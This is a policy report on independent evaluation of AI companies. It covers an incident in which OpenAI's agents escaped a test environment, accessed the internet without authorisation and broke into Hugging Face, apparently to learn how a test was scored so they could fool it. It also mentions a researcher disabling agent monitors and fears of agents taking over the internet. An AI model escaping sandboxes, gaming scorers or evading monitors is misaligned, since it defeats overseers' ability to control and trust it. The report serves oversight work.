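The best opportunities to prevent the attack came earlier. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. When OpenAI repaired the software service in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signs.

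An outsider with access to incident records and to the staff who noticed the problem might have pushed for that response. This is far from certain, because OpenAI had not connected the events itself. But OpenAI had the relevant information during training, well before any test of a release candidate would have begun.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. In this respect, customers had better protection than the company's own research systems. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove the safeguards for the test, but its mistake was relying on a test environment that the models could escape.

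The attack partly fits what METR described in the spring. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this was not fully a rogue deployment, but for days OpenAI did not know what they were doing. Once it began investigating the 19 July alert, it connected the activity to Hugging Face within about a day, which is consistent with METR's view that agents could not hide a large operation from an active investigation.

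### Outside investigation of incidents

On 28 July METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them thoroughly. They would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed, whether they deceived people, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the company's planned remedies would address it.

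OpenAI had by then agreed to let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the examination, which two METR staff members did with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table compares METR's proposal, as The Decoder summarised it, with what the investigators got.

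| METR's proposal | The investigation in July and August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main research model, which OpenAI had shut down |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many missing some activity |
| Interviews with staff | OpenAI staff answered questions |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
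| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the work. It had planned only two days on site but invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. METR used about $400,000 of free model credits for the work.

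The investigators could not read so much material themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them. METR noticed no lies but found errors, and thought the agents sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably. More time, or models from another company, would have reduced this problem.

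The investigation still corrected the public account. OpenAI had first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. METR found that they seemed to be looking more for how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. This matters because a company that accepts the first explanation might only hide the answers better.

METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, objected that only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the incident. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that can work with groups such as METR. METR's president testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter,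 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

A federal body could insist on examining the events in May that OpenAI excluded from this investigation. But it would take time to set up, and companies might write less down if they expected a subpoena. For now, a campaigner could ask developers to agree on the terms of an outside investigation before an incident, when neither side knows what it would reveal.

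### What should trigger a test

A demand that covers internal models cannot use the release date to decide when testing starts. It could instead require a test when a model is first used internally, when it crosses a capability threshold, or on fixed dates.

First internal use is closest to what METR asked for in 2025. A developer could convincingly object to a literal reading of "first use", because training produces a stream of checkpoints and staff try many of them briefly. If each needed an outside test lasting 20 business days, research would almost stop, and staff would have to wait to study the models whose flaws they needed to understand. Delaney and colleagues avoid most of this problem by asking for a risk report only when a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model.

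The Hugging Face incident shows how easily a narrower trigger could miss a dangerous model. A rule about "widespread" use would probably not have covered the research model, because few employees used it, though those employees ran a very large number of agents with it. A rule that exempted testing would have missed it too. The trigger should therefore depend on how many people use the model, how many agents the company runs, and what those agents can reach. Outsiders cannot test a model before anyone runs it, but they could check beforehand how well the test environment is isolated.

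A capability threshold would focus evaluators' time on the models most likely to be dangerous. Developers could object that the measurements are too unreliable to determine which models get tested. If the threshold had been a time horizon of 100 hours, only one of METR's three ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would have triggered a test. Developers could also say that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, since eventually every new model will cross it.

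Campaigners have their own reasons to be wary of thresholds. The company usually does the measuring, and has to run the model to do it. An ability threshold may also fail to capture a change in behaviour. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent, which probably contributed to the attack.

A fixed calendar leaves the least room for argument about definitions. It also suits an assessment of the whole company, which is why METR designed its pilot to be repeated periodically. A developer could object that some assessments would find nothing new, while others would take up its engineers' time just before a launch. The pilot did require substantial work from staff at all four companies. A developer could reduce that work by agreeing the dates well in advance and updating its earlier answers instead of starting again.

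The interval between assessments matters a great deal. METR closed its window in mid-March and tentatively planned the next assessment for late 2026, so the whole Hugging Face incident fell between the two. On a three-month cycle, the second window would have run from mid-May to mid-June, when the first signs were appearing in training. The California and New York laws already suggest a three-month interval for companies' own reports, and an outsider could review each report as it came out.

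The most practical demand would probably combine regular assessments with an extra one whenever a company starts using a substantially riskier model or has a serious incident. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies already state when they will evaluate models, including during training. Outsiders could join some of those evaluations, so companies would not need an entirely new schedule.

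Someone must still decide whether a new model is "substantially riskier". If the company decides alone, it has the same discretion that Google had under the Seoul commitments. The company could instead give the evaluator the main test results and intended uses of each major new internal model, and let the evaluator choose which to examine.

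## The September 2026 pledges to embed outside evaluators

An embedded evaluator has access close to that of an employee but works for an organisation that the developer neither owns nor governs. Because the evaluator is always inside the company, work can start without a release date or a capability threshold to trigger it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to embed outside evaluators at the company, and the heads of four other companies publicly backed the idea within a week. By early December, METR had a team inside Anthropic, and six companies had made the weaker promise to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

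### Firm commitments and expressions of support

Amodei (2026) made the pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as part of a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

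Under his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and finally governments would seek a global arrangement. The evaluators come first because somebody has to check whether companies keep the later promises. They would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

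Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." The commitment is firm because it binds a particular company and does not depend on competitors making the same one. Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), describes the access as permanent, but Amodei called it "ongoing". Because the promise is voluntary, the company can end the access when it chooses.

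The position of the other companies is less clear. An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum on 18 September cites posts on X by Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and welcomes them as calls to embed evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes chief executives as having "committed" to host such assessments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says only that Altman and Musk had responded favourably to Amodei. A chief executive can sincerely want evaluators throughout the industry without having promised to admit a particular team by a particular date. Campaigners would do best to treat such statements as support until the company names an evaluator and a starting date.

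On 22 September, soon after expressing support, OpenAI said it would open its models to independent scrutiny earlier in their development, and published a document setting out what outside assessors should examine.

| Company | Position on embedding in September | White House Accord | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Firm commitment | Signed | METR team at work inside the company |
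| OpenAI | Support, then a plan for outside assessments | Signed | Auditor due by 31 December |
| Google (DeepMind) | Support from Hassabis | Signed | Auditor due by 31 December |
| xAI | Support from Musk | Signed | Auditor due by 31 December |
| Microsoft | Support from Nadella | Not a signatory | Not covered by the deadline |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not among the five cited by the Forum | Signed | Auditor due by 31 December |

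### The White House Accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not limit the Accord to some future system. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord's terms as voluntary and says they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

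Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company can therefore keep the pledge without embedding anyone, for example by hiring a firm to inspect documents for two weeks.

The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed them with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has to do:

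| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic in-house standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

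The audit deadline applies only to hiring the auditors. As Stan points out, no date is set for them to finish. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve, meet the deadline and receive its first report a year later. The dated commitment also doesn't specify what the auditors may see or whether the results will be made public.

Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may arrive before there are any standards to audit against. Because the standards are internal, the auditor could end up checking only whether the company follows rules it wrote itself. That would still be worth knowing, since a company that breaks its own safety rules is unlikely to be careful elsewhere, but it would not show whether the rules were strict enough.

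Basu (2026), writing for Axios in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is broadly fair, though the deadlines improve on the Seoul commitments, which let companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". From 1 January anyone can ask each signatory to name its auditor, and a refusal would be hard to explain. The Accord also covers Meta and Nvidia, whose heads are not among the five the Forum cited.

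### What Anthropic has carried out

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

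Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but a team that uses a company's laptops and offices depends on it operationally to some extent. This is hard to avoid, because a developer can protect its secrets more easily on machines it controls. The Forum's signatories also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture may find this condition harder to meet, because a large consultancy is more likely than a nonprofit to have such business. Anthropic could deal with this by publishing any other contracts it has with Accenture.

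Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported for the French technology site Clubic that METR could now publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The review METR published five days after the announcement was still covered by older terms that included a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues based that review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, without the new access, and expected different terms to govern later work.

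Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment that METR published on 5 November, which shows the limits of the new terms. Boero's headline, that the company will not be able to silence its evaluators, is right about their conclusions, but the company can still redact their evidence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) confirmed in November that the work had begun. He also made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future law, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and controls on the general pace of development. A law would matter even for a company that already complies, because the company could no longer send the evaluators away after a bad report.

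Amodei also argues for acting before any law exists. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This fits the events of September, when four rivals backed embedding within days. But they had many other reasons, including public alarm over the Hugging Face incident, and backing an idea is much easier than giving six outsiders access to internal systems. Whether those companies admit evaluators on similar terms will be better evidence.

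### Competing terms for embedded evaluation

Organisations with different interests have made five competing sets of proposals for what "embedded" should mean. Some of the evaluators among them stand to gain work from the access they propose.

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, who all signed in a personal capacity, include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce. The letter's five minimum conditions cover independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. The signatories want evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk to staff one to one. The only exceptions would protect the data of customers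 and other third parties.

Two of the Forum's conditions address problems that earlier evaluators faced. Companies would have to let evaluators speak to the board promptly and "unfiltered", so that an executive could not withhold a warning. They would also have to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, for unflattering findings. The signatories also want funding arrangements that would let an evaluator publish a harsh report without fearing for its budget.

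OpenAI's document, by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts, builds on the idea of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that each claim in it should specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Several assessors would examine different parts, from training through internal use to public release. They would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in practice, and whether the training methods reward deception. Others would have grey-box access to test the safeguards against jailbreaks.

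OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it, and to be able to request redactions. If assessors can refuse those requests, developers would have less power than Anthropic has over METR's reports. A delay for fixes is reasonable for a jailbreak, which a company might repair in days. It is more of a problem for a finding that training rewards deception, since a proper repair could mean retraining the model. Without a maximum delay, the most serious findings could stay private the longest.

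Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess the training run. They would examine intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts during training, the tasks it practised on, its reward signals and the examples it learned from. They would also check how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, because by then a model may have learned to hide behaviour that an earlier version might have shown openly. The Hugging Face incident gives this some support, because the first warning signs appeared during training. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome.

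The GovAI paper, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, covers seven questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Its recommendations are more specific than most of the others. It recommends that developers begin now and cover at least how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The assessment should be continuous, evaluators should publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and everyone should know in advance whom to alert about an urgent problem.

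METR set out its approach on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. The most distinctive term is METR's right to tell readers about redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR used this right in November.

| Proposal | Main terms | Questions for anyone drafting a demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Access equal to senior risk staff; several evaluators; direct line to the board; protection from retaliation; redaction only for listed interests | How long must the access last? Who pays if the company may not influence funding? |
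| OpenAI | Review of safety cases; grey-box tests of safeguards; time for fixes before publication; requests for redaction | How long may a fix take? Who decides if the assessor refuses a redaction? |
| Apollo Research | Assessment of the whole training run, including checkpoints, rewards and responses to warnings | Which training runs count? How much of the record must the company keep? |
| GovAI | Continuous work in at least three areas; detailed public reports every quarter; agreed escalation | Who receives an urgent warning, and what must they do? |
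| METR | Right to disclose redactions and whether the findings depend on them | Which information may the company redact at all? |

These terms are mostly compatible. GovAI's quarterly reports, for example, could limit OpenAI's time for fixes. A developer would have until the next report to repair a fault, and the evaluator would then publish the finding, leaving out only instructions that could help an attacker. METR's right to disclose redactions would be useful under any of the other proposals.

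The main conflict is over who controls redaction. The Forum's signatories would allow redaction only to protect a few critical interests, such as intellectual property, whereas Anthropic's November contract allowed it for any non-public information. Anthropic could argue that details which might speed up other developers fall within the Forum's categories, but under the Forum's terms it would have to make that argument for each passage it wanted to redact.

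### AI Assurance Levels

The word "embedded" describes where evaluators work, not how far anyone can rely on their conclusions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage, director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels to rate that reliability. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

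These assurance levels are easy to confuse with the three access levels, AL1 to AL3, in Charnock and colleagues' earlier paper. An access level describes what an evaluator can use, such as a model's gradients, while an assurance level describes how much confidence the finished work deserves. An evaluator with full white-box access for one week might still provide only low assurance, because the company could change the model or its practices the week after.

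An evaluator's findings may be unreliable because they are out of date or because the company deceived the evaluator. A one-off audit may be accurate on the day it ends but out of date within a month. Continuous evaluation solves the first problem, but an evaluator who works in the office all year can still be misled if they see only the records that managers choose to share. To rule this out, the evaluator needs ways to check the company's account independently, such as drawing their own sample from the raw logs or interviewing staff whom managers did not select.

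An auditor hired under the White House Accord could do an audit at the bottom of the scale and still satisfy the pledge. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 belongs near the bottom, since METR had only days to do it and assumed that OpenAI's written answers were true. Its recent work at Anthropic is probably higher, because METR could compare the company's claims with interviews and internal data. But Anthropic controls the systems that METR uses, so the arrangement is some way from the top.

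The lowest level of assurance can be enough for a narrow claim. A short audit can check whether a particular safeguard was working in December, but checking whether a company is keeping its models under control as it trains each new one requires continuous work. A campaigner can ask a company which level on the scale its auditor will provide and compare the answer with the company's public safety claims.

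### Whether access produces evidence

The title of a 2026 Brookings Institution article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, states an obvious objection to the pledges. The article raises the question of how to make sure the results are useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

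A company could truthfully announce that evaluators had complete access to its systems even if they had learned very little. METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not measure the model's abilities reliably. In another assessment, inside Anthropic, much of the evidence METR saw was open to several interpretations.

The reply is that access is necessary, even though it is not enough. Without the logs, even an expert outsider could not find out what a company's agents did last month. Embedding also makes some tests easier to repeat, since the same team can run them on each new model and compare the results. When the evidence is inconclusive, an evaluator who is allowed to publish can explain why, as METR did both times.

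The objection is a reason not to count access as an achievement in itself. A press release about six evaluators and their laptops describes what a company has provided, but the public needs to know which questions the evaluators tried to answer, what methods they used and which questions they had to leave open. GovAI's quarterly reports would be a natural place to publish this information, and a developer that wanted credit for hosting evaluators could agree to the reports in advance.

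### Auditing before standards exist

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" companies. An auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted way to check it. In her view, the science of how humans might lose control of AI has neither. Companies describe their safety in terms too general to prove or disprove. They report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. According to Cotra, no company has published a set of safety claims that covers all the important questions.

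A premature audit could do harm. If an auditor uses an unvalidated method to confirm a vague claim, the public may take the result as a certificate of safety. The Accord's timetable adds to this risk by having companies hire auditors before their own minimum standards are due.

Cotra wants evaluators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing the evidence so that shared standards can develop from it. She does not conclude that evaluators should stay outside, and an embedded team is well placed to do this work, so her argument is mainly about what the team should do once inside.

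Some auditing is also possible now. Even without a mature science of alignment, auditors can establish whether a company monitors all its internal agents, whether those agents have more permissions than its policy allows, and whether staff followed up on an alarm. Two of GovAI's three priority areas, agent monitoring and agent permissions, consist largely of such questions. Only the third, whether the models are aligned, is directly subject to Cotra's problem. OpenAI's rule that safety claims should include their conditions and limits would also give auditors more definite claims to check, though OpenAI would still choose which claims to make.

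It would therefore be sensible for evaluators to do both jobs but label them differently. They could report pass or fail on factual questions about a company's practices, and present their alignment work as an investigation with uncertain results. A reader could then see that a company had followed its monitoring policy without concluding that its models were safe.

### Independence from inside the company

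*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges suspects that the same rule would disqualify METR.

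Embedding could strengthen such ties. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will get to know and probably like many of them, and may come to see problems as the company does. They may also hope to work there one day. Even an honest evaluator might give a friendly engineer's explanation more credit than it deserves.

METR's record is a partial answer, since its October review criticised Anthropic's risk report while Anthropic still held a veto. But METR did that work from a document, before the new arrangement governed its reviews, so its record cannot show how a team will behave after a year of working inside the company.

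An evaluator that stays outside to protect its independence has to rely on what the company chooses to send. It is probably better to keep the access and limit evaluators' ties to the company. The Forum's letter calls for several organisations in each company and encourages them to publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one team's friendships to shape the whole account. Evaluators could also rotate their staff between companies and have someone who is not embedded review each report. A rotated team, though, needs time to learn how the new company works and may carry knowledge from one competitor to another.

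These measures would do little about the evaluators' lack of authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fits their daily presence but not their power, because a bank supervisor acts for a regulator and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR also has no power to order changes at Anthropic.

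Karpf raises a broader version of the same concern. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slower pace might help preserve its lead.

Amodei replies that voluntary embedding is only a first step. He called on governments to require other companies to match it, and his outline for a law in November includes it. A company that wanted only to avoid oversight would have little reason to ask for such a law unless it expected to write the terms. Until a law exists, a developer could give up some of its power by contract. It could promise a fixed term of access, state the few grounds on which it may end the arrangement early, and let the evaluators publish their reasons if it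 does.

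## METR in 2026: staff and money as a limit on testing

If four more developers gave METR the access it has at Anthropic, METR could not staff the work. It has six people inside Anthropic, so the same arrangement at five companies would take 30 people. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, along with seven people in operations. Developers therefore have some grounds to say that there are too few evaluators to meet a broad demand for testing.

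### METR's resources

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, which she runs. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes her as saying in May that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development". She said they were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, to respond to all the safety claims developers make, and to run every assessment that companies and governments asked for.

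Money has since become less of a problem for METR. On 14 August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The previous November, it had estimated that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or about $15 million in total. The commitments are more than four times that amount, though donors may pay them over several years.

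金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, put METR's staff at 35 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000. Barnes said METR could raise the funds it needed but could not find enough suitable researchers. Hiring also depends on money, however. In an earlier fundraising note, Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with developers for the same people, whose pay was rising steeply. METR's president, Chris Painter, says its salaries are now close to the companies', but it has no shares to offer.

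Barnes and Painter lead METR, which wants to grow, so they have an interest in reporting a shortage. But Gyges, who thinks METR is unfit to check Anthropic, also argues that its staff of about 35 is far too small to oversee a company with thousands of employees.

METR lists only two model evaluations in partnership with developers in 2026, compared with six in 2025. That count understates its work, since it also tested several Claude Mythos models, assessed four companies and investigated the Hugging Face incident. The change was probably at least partly deliberate. In its progress report for March to June, METR said regular assessments of whole companies were much more promising for judging misalignment than testing a single model at release.

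### How many people testing would take

Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and a team of five people spends four weeks testing each model for one kind of risk. That makes 30 tests and 600 person-weeks of work. If each person works 46 weeks a year, the testing would take about 13 full-time staff.

Four weeks matches the 20 business days in the EU Code. Six releases a year is realistic for Anthropic, whose models in 2026 included Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The size of the team is harder to estimate. Jurkovic and two colleagues called their review of Anthropic's report "relatively lightweight". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models, lists 11 contributors. Such lists are a rough guide to team size, because some contributors may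 have worked for only a few days.

| Work, for five developers | Tests a year | Weeks each | Staff each | Person-weeks | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30 | 4 | 5 | 600 | 13 |
| METR's time with Opus 5.5, a team of three | 30 | 2 | 3 | 180 | 4 |
| EU benchmark, a team of six | 30 | 4 | 6 | 720 | 16 |
| EU benchmark, a team of 11 | 30 | 4 | 11 | 1,320 | 29 |
| Two 11-week assessments of each company, a team of six | 10 | 11 | 6 | 660 | 14 |
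| A permanent team of six in each company | – | All year | 6 | 1,380 | 30 |

METR could run short tests with small teams and still have most of its technical staff free for other work, but it could not provide a team of 11 for every release or a permanent team in every company.

These figures also leave out the time needed to invent new tests, which Barnes named as one of METR's main difficulties. If evaluators spent half their time on that, the starting estimate would double from 13 people to 26, about the size of METR's technical staff. The estimate of 13 also covers only one kind of risk. The EU Code lists four, so covering them all at 13 people each would take about 52. METR could not simply lend staff to fill gaps elsewhere, because SecureBio's biology tests need biologists and Apollo Research has spent years studying scheming. The UK AI Security Institute covers more subjects and receives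 £80 million a year, more than METR's donors committed in total.

A shortage of evaluators is a poor reason to allow no outside scrutiny, because some valuable work takes very few people. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents, and disabled or fooled some of them with modest effort. METR notes that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so the same attack would be very hard for current models. The exercise still found weaknesses that Anthropic could repair.

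### When releases overlap

With 30 four-week tests a year, an evaluator would have 2.3 tests running at once on average, but more in the busiest weeks. Thirteen people can form two teams of five, with three to spare. If release dates fell at random, three or more tests would be running at once about 40% of the time, and the evaluator would then have to shorten a test, split a team or turn a developer away. To have enough people 97% of the time, it would need five teams, or 25 people.

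Release dates may cluster more than that, because competitors often release models in response to each other's launches. A single developer can also create the overlap. METR published its summary of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 the next day, in the middle of its 11-week assessment inside Anthropic.

Secrecy makes it harder for METR to share staff between tests, because a researcher who moves from one company's test to another's learns the secrets of both.

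Advance notice would help more than a somewhat larger staff. Developers could tell evaluators in confidence, for example three months ahead, when they expect to supply a final checkpoint. Evaluators could then hire contractors or prepare some tests early. Developers may object that launch dates are commercially sensitive and often change, but METR already keeps more valuable secrets, and even an unreliable forecast would be better than a few days' warning.

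### What a year of testing would cost

METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists base pay of $250,000 to $450,000. At that pay, thirteen people would cost roughly $3 million to $6 million a year before benefits, offices and security.

Computing could cost more than staff. If each of the 30 tests used about $400,000 in model credits, as METR's Hugging Face investigation did, the credits would be worth $12 million. The yearly bill for one kind of risk would then be about $15 million to $18 million. That investigation relied unusually heavily on AI agents to read transcripts, so an ordinary test might use fewer credits. Supplying the credits also costs a developer less than an evaluator would pay for them.

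Cybersecurity tests have a further expense. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

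On these estimates, METR's $71 million would pay for about four years of release testing for one kind of risk, if METR did nothing else. Testing for all four risks in the EU Code could cost about that much every year, assuming each costs about the same to test.

### Who can cut an evaluator off

| Source of money | Who can end it | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | The donors | Donors may hold stakes in developers |
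| Fees from developers | The company under test | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its next contract |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund's managers, or the companies acting together | The industry may influence which evaluators the fund chooses |
| Government money | Ministers or legislators | Testing may follow political priorities |

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED, along with the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. METR has many donors, so it could lose one without having to close. In an earlier note, Barnes was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding, but METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

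Gyges finds two remaining links to the industry. METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving's main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but concedes he cannot prove it. The link is indirect, and it would worry readers less if METR's reports on Anthropic disclosed it.

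The free tokens are the more awkward tie to developers, because developers sell tokens. An evaluator has to get an unreleased model from its developer, and paying for access would not make the evaluator more independent. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, which is closer to an ordinary subsidy. A developer could withdraw that subsidy without refusing any tests. METR could reduce this risk by publishing the value of the tokens each company gives it and paying for its general research with donations.

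Fees have the advantage that an evaluator's income rises with the number of tests, and the company that profits from a model pays to have it checked. But they also create a conflict of interest, a problem familiar from accounting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the result prevents the crudest form of this conflict, but the evaluator still knows that OpenAI will choose the next contractor.

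Selling products would create a similar dependence. If Apollo Research sold monitoring software to a developer whose models it also tested, it would have an incentive to keep that developer as a customer, and it might have to judge safeguards that included its own product. It could avoid the worst of these conflicts by declining to assess its customers, but it would then have fewer potential buyers or run fewer tests.

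Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund so that developers would not pay their evaluators directly. Each large developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the evaluators. The model for this proposal is TÜV, the German system of inspection bodies that began when entrepreneurs founded an association after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865.

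If five companies each paid the lowest figure, the fund would have $50 million a year, enough for about three kinds of risk on the estimates above. No single company could punish a critical evaluator by withholding its fee. Unless a law made the payments compulsory, the companies could still agree to stop contributing, or press for a lenient manager. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum help start the fund. This is practical because the Forum's members have the money, but it would give the industry an early say in the rules.

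Government money can be larger and steadier than any of these, as the UK institute's budget shows. It can also support nonprofits such as METR, which has a grant from the UK institute and earns a small part of its income by giving technical assistance to the European AI Office. Neither the UK nor the EU develops a frontier model, so this money creates less of a conflict of interest when METR assesses a company than when it comments on the officials who pay it.

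As long as access is voluntary, a developer can refuse to share its next model under any of the four arrangements. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to short testing windows and limited connections. Even if independent funding covers its salaries, an evaluator needs a long-term agreement or a law to protect its access to models.

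### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

Evaluators recruit from the companies they test. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. It also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. On that timing, the investigator was not judging a spouse's organisation, though readers could reasonably ask whether talks about the appointment had already begun.

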